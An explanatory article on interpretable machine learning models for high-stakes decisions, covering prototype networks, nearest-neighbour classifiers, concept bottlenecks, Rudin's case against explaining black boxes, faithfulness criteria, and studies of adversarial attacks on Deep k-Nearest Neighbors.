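# Prototype, Nearest-Neighbour and Concept Bottleneck Models as Interpretable Alternatives for High-Stakes Decisions

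## What does "interpretable by design" mean, and why ask it of high-stakes models?

A machine learning model is interpretable by design when its builders design and train it so that the quantities shown to users as an explanation are part of the computation that makes the prediction. More commonly, engineers train an ordinary network for accuracy alone, then use a separate, post-hoc method to explain the finished model or take it apart. Interest in interpretable designs comes largely from medicine, criminal justice and lending, where a wrong prediction can harm someone's health or lead to the loss of their liberty. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a decision as high-stakes if even one miss or false alarm could be too many.

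### From a scan to a score

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On new scans, the AUC was 0.931 for the two sources combined, 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 for the NIH alone, and 0.815 for scans from Indiana.

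The reason seems to be that pneumonia was much more common at one training hospital than the other. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, was right for over 99.9% of the scans from each, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. To check whether pneumonia networks exploit such cues, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was about the same in Indiana (0.732) as on scans from the training hospitals (0.739). When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

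A doctor can't tell from the network's output probability whether the network based it on the lungs or on the token.

To compute a probability from the scan, the model first takes in the scan as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. A large ordinary network, called the backbone, then turns the grid into a short list of numbers, called the embedding. In this case, the backbone had about seven million adjustable numbers and the embedding had 15 entries.

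The numbers in an embedding work like coordinates, so scans with similar numbers are close together in embedding space. The distance between two scans is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If each embedding had only two entries, scans at (1, 2) and (4, 6) would be 5 apart, and scans at (1, 2) and (1, 3) would be 1 apart. Training determines which features make scans close. Two scans may be neighbours because both show a clouded lung, or because both show the same metal token.

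The network then turns the embedding into a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. In the simplest case, it multiplies each entry of the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the products. A fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), where ℓ is the logit, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes 88%. Anyone with the file can inspect these steps, but none of the embedding's 15 entries has a name, and nobody can follow the seven million numbers used to compute them.

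Three families of models put something more legible on this path. Prototype networks compare a new input, or parts of it, with prototypes, which are learned points in embedding space, each tied to one or more training examples. Their explanations take the form "this looks like that". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on the kind that compares parts, 42 of them about images. Nearest-neighbour models base their answer on the stored cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case. The user can judge whether those cases resemble the new one. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts, which are properties with human names such as "bone spur", and then predict the answer from the concepts. A user can change a concept's value by hand and have the model recompute its output, which is called an intervention.

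### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. She argues against keeping the black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it.

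The core of the argument is that an explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person awaiting a diagnosis or a parole decision cannot tell whether their case is among that 10%.

Matching outputs would not be enough in any case, because two models can give the same answer using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a fitted model could predict the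 scores well by using race even if COMPAS did not. Rudin does not claim that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model could not establish whether it does.

Other explanations are accurate but leave out what the user needs. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but it does not show how the network used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. When the black box fails, its owner also has to troubleshoot two models, the black box and its explanation, instead of one.

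Rudin concludes that people should build models that supply their own explanations, and she thinks this is usually possible without losing accuracy. She also suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

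The dilemma works against a stand-in model that is supposed to reproduce the original. It proves less about post-hoc methods in general, because a partial description of a model can be true without being a copy of it. Rudin also infers that if we cannot trust the explanation, we cannot trust the black box either. That seems too quick, because a false explanation of a prediction is no evidence that the prediction is wrong, and we can check predictions in other ways.

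Her X-ray example is also less clear-cut than it looks. She says that a network picked up on the word "portable" in the images, and that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Zech and colleagues describe the word as one of the marks that distinguished one hospital department's scans from another's, and say only that a pneumonia network could learn to associate portable scanners with disease. They noticed those marks by looking through the images by hand. They found the metal token using a post-hoc method, a heatmap of the network that identified hospitals.

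### The case for testing instead

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the opposing position the "Validation View". On this view, a hospital should judge a diagnostic network as it judges a drug, by whether it works and how often it fails. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. If an opaque model is more accurate, choosing an interpretable one means more missed diagnoses or more needless follow-up tests, both of which harm patients. The pneumonia study fits this view rather well, since a test at an outside hospital revealed the weakness.

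A much larger test comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped with detection. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it is a convolutional neural network, an ordinary deep network for images. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Nobody had to understand the network's embedding to establish these results. However, the trial tested radiologists working with the network, so it cannot show how the network would do alone.

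*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* responds to the comparison with drugs by comparing AI to a radiography machine instead. Only specialists may operate such a machine, and they must know something about how it works because it can fail in ways that its users need to control. One can add that a trial measures average performance. It gives a radiologist good reason to trust the software over a year of screening, but doesn't show whether the software has missed something on a particular scan.

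Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, defend the post hoc explanations that Rudin attacks. They accept that these explanations only approximate the model, but argue that human experts also give reasons that do not retrace how they reached a judgment, and that we rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. This is a real benefit, but it does not settle Rudin's question, because an explanation can help a doctor decide when to overrule the software and still misdescribe what the software computed.

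Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on tested reliability and interpretability by design, and judges the last of these the most promising for medicine. We may not have to choose just one, since a hospital can run a trial on an interpretable model as easily as on an opaque one. Rudin's rule applies only where the two models perform equally well. The disagreement becomes serious where the opaque model is more accurate, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

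### What counts as a faithful explanation

Rudin's case for interpretable designs depends on their explanations being true of the model, and calling a design interpretable does not make them true. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) turn this loose idea into five checkable conditions. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept bottleneck.

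Suppose a concept bottleneck model for chest scans gives pneumonia a logit of 2.0. The logit is the sum of 1.4 from the concept "lung opacity", 0.4 from "fluid around the lung" and 0.2 from a residual channel, which carries information to the output without passing through the concepts.

1. Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation take part in producing the output. The 1.4 qualifies, being a term in the sum. A probe, meaning a small classifier that someone trains afterwards to find opacity in the embedding, does not, because an embedding can contain information that the network never uses. Madsen and colleagues have a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a finished model's internal activity as a few active features out of many.
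2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If a user removes the contribution of "lung opacity", the logit should fall by 1.4 to 0.6, and the probability from 88% to about 65%. The condition holds if the predicted and the actual change in the logit differ by no more than a stated tolerance, ξ.
3. Validity: the interventions stay within what training covered. Blacking out a corner of the scan violates this if the network never met blacked-out corners in training, since its output then reflects extrapolation to a strange input. For concepts, the user should keep to values within the range that the model normally produces.
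4. Interpretation: the label accurately describes what the number encodes.
5. Coverage: the labelled quantities account for at least a stated fraction, ζ, of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder openly. In the example they supply 1.8 of the 2.0, or 90%.

Causal faithfulness combines nativeness, agreement and validity, and means that the number correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. Semantic faithfulness combines interpretation and coverage, and means that the label describes what the number encodes and that the labelled numbers account for enough of the prediction to be worth reading.

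A model can meet the causal conditions but fail the semantic ones. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept labelled "sports" whose value also carries information about gender. Changing the value shifts the output by exactly the predicted amount, so the explanation is causally faithful, but part of that shift is due to gender, which a reader would not suspect from the label. This is called leakage, meaning that a concept's value contains information beyond what its label describes. A "lung opacity" concept could similarly carry the identity of the hospital, and the output would still change as predicted.

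Most of the difficulty lies in the semantic conditions. If the logit is a plain sum of contributions, agreement is exact (ξ = 0) by construction, because removing a contribution changes the logit by exactly that amount. This exactness covers only the step from concepts to output, so the sum doesn't show how the backbone arrived at a high value for "lung opacity". The model could also route nearly everything through the residual channel, leaving a decomposition that Madsen and colleagues call "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

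This definition comes from a developer of such models, which matters because an additive bottleneck like the one in Steerling-8B satisfies nativeness and agreement automatically. The definition also sets no values for the thresholds ξ and ζ, so the claim that a model meets all five conditions means little without them. Its scope is narrow as well. Madsen and colleagues offer a guarantee for specified questions, such as which input words mattered to an output or which concepts contributed to it, and "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". The concept module holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the guarantee does not extend to the inner workings of the backbone that feeds it.

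## How does a prototype network reach a decision?

Most prototype networks for images descend from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and trained to identify 200 species of birds from photographs. People who are good at identifying birds tend to justify their answer by pointing at parts, such as a head and wing bars that look like a clay-coloured sparrow's. ProtoPNet computes its answer from comparisons of this kind.

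### From photograph to class scores

The backbone of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network turned a whole scan into one embedding. ProtoPNet's backbone instead turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, each corresponding to a patch about 32 pixels wide. Every embedding has the same number of entries (128, 256 or 512, whichever worked best in testing).

A prototype has that many entries too, which makes it a point in the same space. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, or 2,000 in all. For each one, the network goes through three steps:

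1. It computes the squared distance, d², between the prototype and each of the 49 patch embeddings.
2. It turns each squared distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and discards the rest.

For each species, the final layer multiplies each of the 2,000 similarities by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the species' logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of all the results, an operation called softmax.

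The similarity score rises more steeply as a match gets closer. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21. Increasing d² from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.51, but increasing it from 4 to 4.25 lowers it by only 0.01. Since the network keeps only the best match, a wing prototype scores the same wherever the wing is in the photograph, and a second wing adds nothing to the score.

Suppose there are two species, A and B, with one prototype each. In a new photograph, the patch closest to A's prototype is at a squared distance of 0.5, and the patch closest to B's is at 4. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are log(1.5/0.5001) ≈ 1.10 and log(5/4.0001) ≈ 0.22. Each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other.

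| | d² | Similarity | Added to A's logit | Added to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 0.5 | 1.10 | +1.10 | −0.55 |
| Prototype B | 4 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Logit | | | 0.99 | −0.33 |

These logits give species A a probability of about 79%. If a user deletes prototype A, species A's logit falls by exactly 1.10, to −0.11, and species B's rises by 0.55, to 0.22, so the answer changes to species B. As with an additive concept bottleneck, this exactness doesn't extend to the backbone, so the sum doesn't explain why the backbone placed this patch near that prototype.

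A real explanation is a longer version of the table, with pictures. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show the bird's head beside a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head, with a similarity of 6.499. They then show its wing beside a prototype wing, with a similarity of 4.392, and continue in this way down to the species' total.

### How training places the prototypes

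Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues note that one can cycle through them more than once. The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, while the weights of the final layer stay fixed at +1 and −0.5. The quantity to minimise is

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster loss + λ₂ × separation loss,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. All three are averages over the training images.

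- The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.
- The cluster loss is the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own species, measured for the closest pair.
- The separation loss is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other species, with a minus sign.

If the photograph in the example shows species A, its contributions are 0.24, 0.5 and −4. Lowering the cluster loss moves at least one patch of every image closer to a prototype of the image's species, and lowering the separation loss moves all of the image's patches further from the prototypes of other species.

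Keeping the final layer's weights fixed during this stage prevents the layer from compensating for badly placed prototypes. If a sparrow patch lies close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow logit drops by half of that similarity, and training can correct this only by moving the embeddings or the prototype.

In the second stage, called projection, each prototype moves to the nearest patch embedding from the training images of its own species.

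The third stage fits the weights of the final layer and freezes everything else. It minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights connecting each prototype to species other than its own, which pushes most of those weights from −0.5 to about zero. Chen and colleagues want these weights near zero because they let the network assign a bird to one species because it doesn't look like another. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best. In the example, setting the cross-species weights to zero gives logits of 1.10 and 0.22 and lowers the probability of species A to 71%.

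### What projection adds

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. In an earlier design, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained an autoencoder to draw the picture. Its encoder compresses an image into an embedding, and its decoder turns an embedding, or a prototype, back into an image. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The model then measured the squared distance from this embedding to 15 prototypes, each standing for a whole image, and the output layer weighted those distances without converting them into similarities.

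Their loss had four terms: classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error, a term that pulled every prototype towards at least one training image, and a term that pulled every training image towards at least one prototype. The decoder could then draw each prototype as a digit, but Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic images when the data are photographs.

After projection, each prototype is the embedding of a patch in a known photograph, so the program can display it without a decoder. It runs the photograph through the network, enlarges the 7-by-7 similarity map to the photograph's size, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle is approximate because a patch's embedding can depend on pixels outside its own grid square.

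Projection makes "this looks like that" a description of the computation. "This" is a patch of the new photograph, "that" is a patch of a training photograph, and the network used the distance between their embeddings to reach its answer. Without projection, a program could still display the training patch closest to each prototype, but the network would not have compared the new photograph with that patch. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to designs that skip projection. The closest patch may be arbitrarily far from the prototype, in which case its picture reveals little about the prototype.

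Moving the prototypes can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the change in the logits. It assumes m prototypes per class, with weights of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others. If projection moves the prototypes only a little compared with their distance from the image's patches, the correct class's logit falls by at most Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other class's logit rises by more than Δ. Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. A correct prediction therefore does not change if the top two logits were at least 2Δ apart before projection.

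That guarantee applies only when the network was already very confident. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap has to exceed 13.8. At that gap, the network already gave the top species odds of about a million to one over the runner-up.

Measurements are more informative than the theorem about the effect of replacing prototypes with real patches. In ProtoTree, a variant that arranges prototypes in a tree, the bird prototypes were on average 0.002 from the nearest real patch after training, and replacing them with those patches made practically no difference to accuracy. In other networks, the replacement lowers performance. Ma and colleagues report that ProtoPFormer, a version for vision transformers, omits it for this reason, and that the drop probably occurred because the prototypes were not close enough to any patch.

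Projection ties a prototype to a real patch, but that patch sometimes shows only irrelevant background, such as sky or foliage. Chen and colleagues detect these prototypes by looking at the training patches closest to each one. If the patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represents background, and the program can delete it.

### Reducing the number of prototypes

A model with 2,000 prototypes is too large for anyone to read in full. Many of the prototypes are near-duplicates, because each species needs its own prototype even for a feature it shares with other species. According to Elhadri and colleagues, several later designs aim to reduce this duplication.

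One approach is to check for prototypes in sequence. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, a decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. There, the network finds the image patch closest to the prototype, at distance d, and sends the image down the "present" branch with weight e^(−d) and down the "absent" branch with weight 1 − e^(−d). A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the weight to "present", and a distance of 2 sends 14%. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share of the total weight that reaches the leaf at its end. Each leaf stores a probability for every species, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by each leaf's share.

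Training needs this soft division because gradient descent requires outputs that change smoothly. After training, a user can follow only the most probable path, which gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of the bird photographs. A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the branches whose leaves gave all species almost equal probabilities. This left about 200 prototypes, with at most nine on any one path.

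The small tree also makes some shortcuts easy to see. One ProtoTree distinguished a grey catbird from a black tern by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs mostly had sky or water behind them. This is the same kind of shortcut as the metal token in the chest X-rays, but here it appears in the model as a picture of a leaf.

Another approach is to let species share prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that respond to the same feature. Distance in embedding space is a poor way to find them, because the separation loss has pushed the prototypes of different species apart even where both show a bright belly. ProtoPShare therefore compares two prototypes by summing the squared differences between their scores on each training image. If the sum is small, it transfers one prototype's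 weights to the other and briefly refits the final layer. In one model, 18 prototypes from 17 classes merged into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

ProtoPool, from the same research group, learns during training which prototypes the classes should share. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, gave all bird species a common pool of 202 prototypes and each species up to ten slots to fill from it. Each slot starts with equal weight on every prototype in the pool. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these weights and gradually concentrates them on one prototype, while keeping the choice smooth enough for gradient descent to adjust. A loss term discourages a species from using the same prototype twice. At projection, a shared prototype moves to the nearest patch from any of the species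 that use it.

ProtoPool uses a pool of prototypes instead of a tree because a tree can classify a bird by the features it lacks. For example, a tree may classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, but many other birds lack these too. ProtoPool's weights start at 1 for a species' own slots and 0 for all other species' slots, so only features that are present count towards the decision.

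ProtoPool also changes how the score is calculated. ProtoPNet uses a prototype's highest similarity to any patch of the photograph, and ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity across all patches from it. A prototype of plain sky matches much of the photograph about equally well, so its average is close to its maximum and its score is low. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype for black and white striped wings had a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, giving a score of 5.58. The subtraction also helps in training, because every patch influences the score, whereas in ProtoPNet only the best match does.

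### Flexible parts and transformer backbones

A ProtoPNet prototype covers one grid position or a fixed rectangle of positions, so it matches poorly when a bird turns its head. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds each prototype from four or nine parts that can shift independently. The network uses a learned function to compute each part's offset from the photograph's embeddings, then compares the part with the embedding at the shifted position.

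This design measures similarity by the angle between two embeddings, so all embeddings must have the same length. Offsets often land between grid positions, and ordinary averaging of the neighbouring embeddings would change the length. Donnelly and colleagues preserve the length by averaging the squares of the entries and taking the square root. The explanation is more detailed than ProtoPNet's because it matches each part of a prototype to a part of the bird. However, it doesn't cover how the network computes the offsets.

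Vision transformers pose a deeper problem because they divide the image into patches, represent each as an embedding called a token, and repeatedly mix information between all the tokens through a mechanism called attention. By the last layer, the token for a patch of sky can contain information about a bird elsewhere in the image. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022, *ProtoPFormer*) put ProtoPNet's prototype layer on top of a vision transformer and found that the best matches were scattered over the photograph, including the background.

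ProtoPFormer uses two sets of prototypes. The network compares global prototypes with the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image, and local prototypes with the patch tokens. It uses the attention weights to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token, and keeps only the patches that contributed most (81 per photograph for birds). A further loss term treats each local prototype's similarity map as a bell-shaped peak, and penalises peaks that are too wide or too close to others of the same species. The final logits are a weighted sum of the results from the two sets.

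Ma and colleagues object to the global prototypes because a class token corresponds to no particular part of the image, so there is nothing to show as "that". Their model, ProtoViT, uses only patch tokens and keeps the projection step. Each prototype consists of several sub-prototypes, each the size of one token. The program finds the most similar pair of sub-prototype and token, sets both aside, and repeats the search among neighbouring tokens until every sub-prototype has a match. Training can also switch off sub-prototypes that a prototype does not need, so that a small feature such as an eye uses fewer than a wing does.

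ProtoViT only partly avoids the problem, though. Before matching, it subtracts the class token from every patch token. Because of this subtraction and attention, the same patch would have a different embedding in a different photograph. The picture of a matched patch shows the token's position in the image, but some of the token's information may come from elsewhere in the image.

### Prototypes without stored points

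A prototype can be a real patch and still confuse people if the patches that match it look unrelated. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) try to correct this. Their design drops the stored prototypes and, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, makes the backbone's own output interpretable. Each entry of a patch embedding serves as one prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applied PIP-Net to chest X-rays using a backbone whose patch embeddings have 768 entries, so the model had 768 prototypes.

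At each position, a softmax turns the entries into shares that add up to 1. For instance, raw values of 5, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, so each patch tends to belong to a single prototype. For each prototype, the network keeps the largest share found anywhere in the image. A final layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these shares. The weights can't be negative, and training reduces most of them to zero. If no prototype matches any part of the image well, every class therefore gets a low score, and the model can abstain.

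Consistency comes from an extra training phase, which *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes as contrastive pretraining. The network receives two altered copies of the same image, and the loss is lower when corresponding patches get the same prototype in both. Another loss term keeps the network from assigning every patch to one prototype. This phase needs no class labels.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, call PIP-Net's prototypes indirect because the model never compares a patch with a stored point. There is therefore nothing to project, and users have to learn what a prototype means from the training patches that activate it most. Ma and colleagues' objection seems to have less force here than against a network that simply skips projection. A share close to 1 means the patch belongs almost completely to the prototype,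 whereas the closest patch to a stored point may still be a poor match. A high share does not guarantee that the patches make sense together, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often come across prototypes whose meaning is unclear.

### Editing a trained network

Setting a bad prototype's weight to zero removes it but leaves the other weights tuned to its presence. Retraining with a penalty on the prototype can take days if it goes through several rounds, and the prototype may still have some influence afterwards.

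*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many different final layers perform about equally well. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss stays below a chosen limit. Nobody can compute it for an entire deep network, so the paper's method, Proto-RSet, freezes the backbone and the prototypes and allows each prototype a weight only for its own class. A network with 2,000 prototypes then has only 2,000 weights to vary.

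Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss. Near w*, the loss L is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the table of second derivatives, which records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The weights that keep the loss under the limit therefore fill an ellipsoid centred on w*, stretched in the directions where a change costs little.

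To remove a prototype, the program intersects the ellipsoid with the plane on which that prototype's weight is zero. The intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can repeat the operation, and choosing new weights takes seconds. The other weights change to compensate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable final layer uses the prototype, and the program warns the user.

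Donnelly and colleagues tested this on a bird classifier that they had spoiled by adding coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 species, with one colour per species. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average and had a corrected model after about 34 minutes, including two minutes of computing time.

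The skin cancer example is more troubling because the network relied heavily on a prototype with no obvious medical meaning. Of the network's 21 prototypes for classifying skin lesions, ten either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers could remove nine of these without any loss of accuracy. Proto-RSet warned against removing the tenth, which seemed to focus on something other than the lesion, and when the researchers removed it anyway, test accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. Proto-RSet can offer replacements drawn from randomly chosen patches of the training images, but they all come from the same frozen backbone, so if its embeddings mix the lesion with its surroundings, the new prototypes will too.

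## How do nearest-neighbour and other distance-based models decide?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training cases and classifies a new case by finding the k stored cases closest to it. In the simplest version, each neighbour gets one vote. If k is 5 and four of the closest scans showed pneumonia, the classifier predicts pneumonia. The distance can use raw measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, or the embeddings that a neural network backbone computes. Raw distances tend to work badly for images, which have thousands of pixels, so designers usually use embeddings instead.

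ProtoPNet also decides by distance, but its 2,000 reference points are learned in training, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the stored cases themselves as evidence. A hospital could therefore add a new case or delete a mislabelled one, and the change would take effect at once. If the deleted case had helped to train the backbone, however, it would still influence the embeddings. The drawback is that users cannot review the evidence in advance, as they could with a small set of prototypes, because each new input brings up different neighbours.

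The number of neighbours affects both the explanation and the accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaced the output layers of a network pretrained on tables of data with an average of the training labels. On 55 datasets, the nearest-neighbour version reached 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for an ordinary output network, but it averaged over about 12% of the training cases, which would be 1,200 cases out of 10,000. With five neighbours, few enough for a person to read, accuracy was 81.3%.

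### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied the lookup to every layer of a network instead of only the last. Their aim was to detect inputs for which the training data offer little support. They take a network that someone has trained in the usual way and change only how it produces an answer:

1. The program runs the new input through the network and records the output of each layer.
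2. At each layer, it finds the 75 training examples whose outputs are most similar.
3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity score.
4. It compares the score with those of a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples kept out of training. The label's p-value is the share of calibration examples whose score, for their true label, is at least as high.
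5. It predicts the label with the highest p-value, and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network for handwritten digits has four layers, giving 300 neighbours, and 290 of them are sixes. The score for "6" is 10, the number of neighbours with other labels. If 450 of 750 calibration digits score 10 or more, the credibility is 60%. This means that 60% of the calibration digits had as little support from their neighbours, or less, not that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. Now suppose the input is a letter, and the most common label among its 300 neighbours is "4", with 120. The score is 180, and if only 15 calibration digits score 180 or more, the credibility is 2%.

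This is a borderline case of interpretability by design. The neighbours' labels determine the prediction, but the network is not trained to place similar cases together for reasons a person would accept.

Accuracy hardly changed from the plain network's, falling from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and rising slightly on house numbers and traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel then gave the networks inputs unlike anything in their training data, and compared the average credibility with the plain network's average probability for its top answer.

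| Unfamiliar input | Credibility | Plain network's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, for the handwritten-digit network | 6% | 33% |
| Rotated handwritten digits | 9% | 31% |
| Objects and animals, for the house-number network | 15% | 52% |
| Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because credibility is also lower than the plain network's probability on many ordinary inputs. The number of good inputs a user would have to reject to catch the bad ones is what matters in practice.

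The neighbours also serve as an explanation. An image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had linked the mistake to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images labelled "basketball" and found that seven showed black players and three showed white players. The ball was often in the air and similar in colour to the football. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest training images with that label all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds like the one in the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the ball contributed to the first label. The neighbours alone could not have established this, since they also resembled the photograph in skin colour, pose and clothing. The cropping is better evidence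 because it changed the input.

### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel also hoped that the method would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by gradient descent, which is hard to use against a neighbour lookup because a stored case is either among the nearest 75 or it isn't, and small changes to the input usually don't affect the vote. The method had mixed results against attacks designed for the plain network. One attack cut the plain network's accuracy on digits to 0.7% and left Deep k-Nearest Neighbors at 94.4%, but another left it at 16.8%. Credibility was mostly low when the answer was wrong.

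Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, got around the missing gradient by replacing the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. They reduced accuracy on digits from 98.83% to 17.44% by changing each pixel by at most a fifth of its range. Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 10% would have missed 28% of these attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%. *AdvKnn* (2019), from another group, also found credibility ineffective at detecting its attacks.

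Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, used a stronger attack and measured how far they had to move a digit in pixel space to change the answer. The average distance was 1.40 for a plain network, 1.75 for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and 2.83 for a network trained on adversarial examples, so the lookup helped a little, but much less than adversarial training, which already existed. Credibility performed better in this test than before. To fool the method with the highest possible credibility, they had to move the digit by 4.03 on average, a change people could see. They add that a better attack might overturn this result.

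Later researchers simplified the idea of flagging unfamiliar inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a test by Sun and colleagues that needs no labels and only one layer. It measures the distance from the new input's embedding to its k-th nearest training example, and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold that, for example, 95% of the training examples stay below. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) includes this test among its standard detectors. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is now used mainly for comparison, as in *DANCE* (2026), which uses a one-layer version.

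### Adding stored text to a language model

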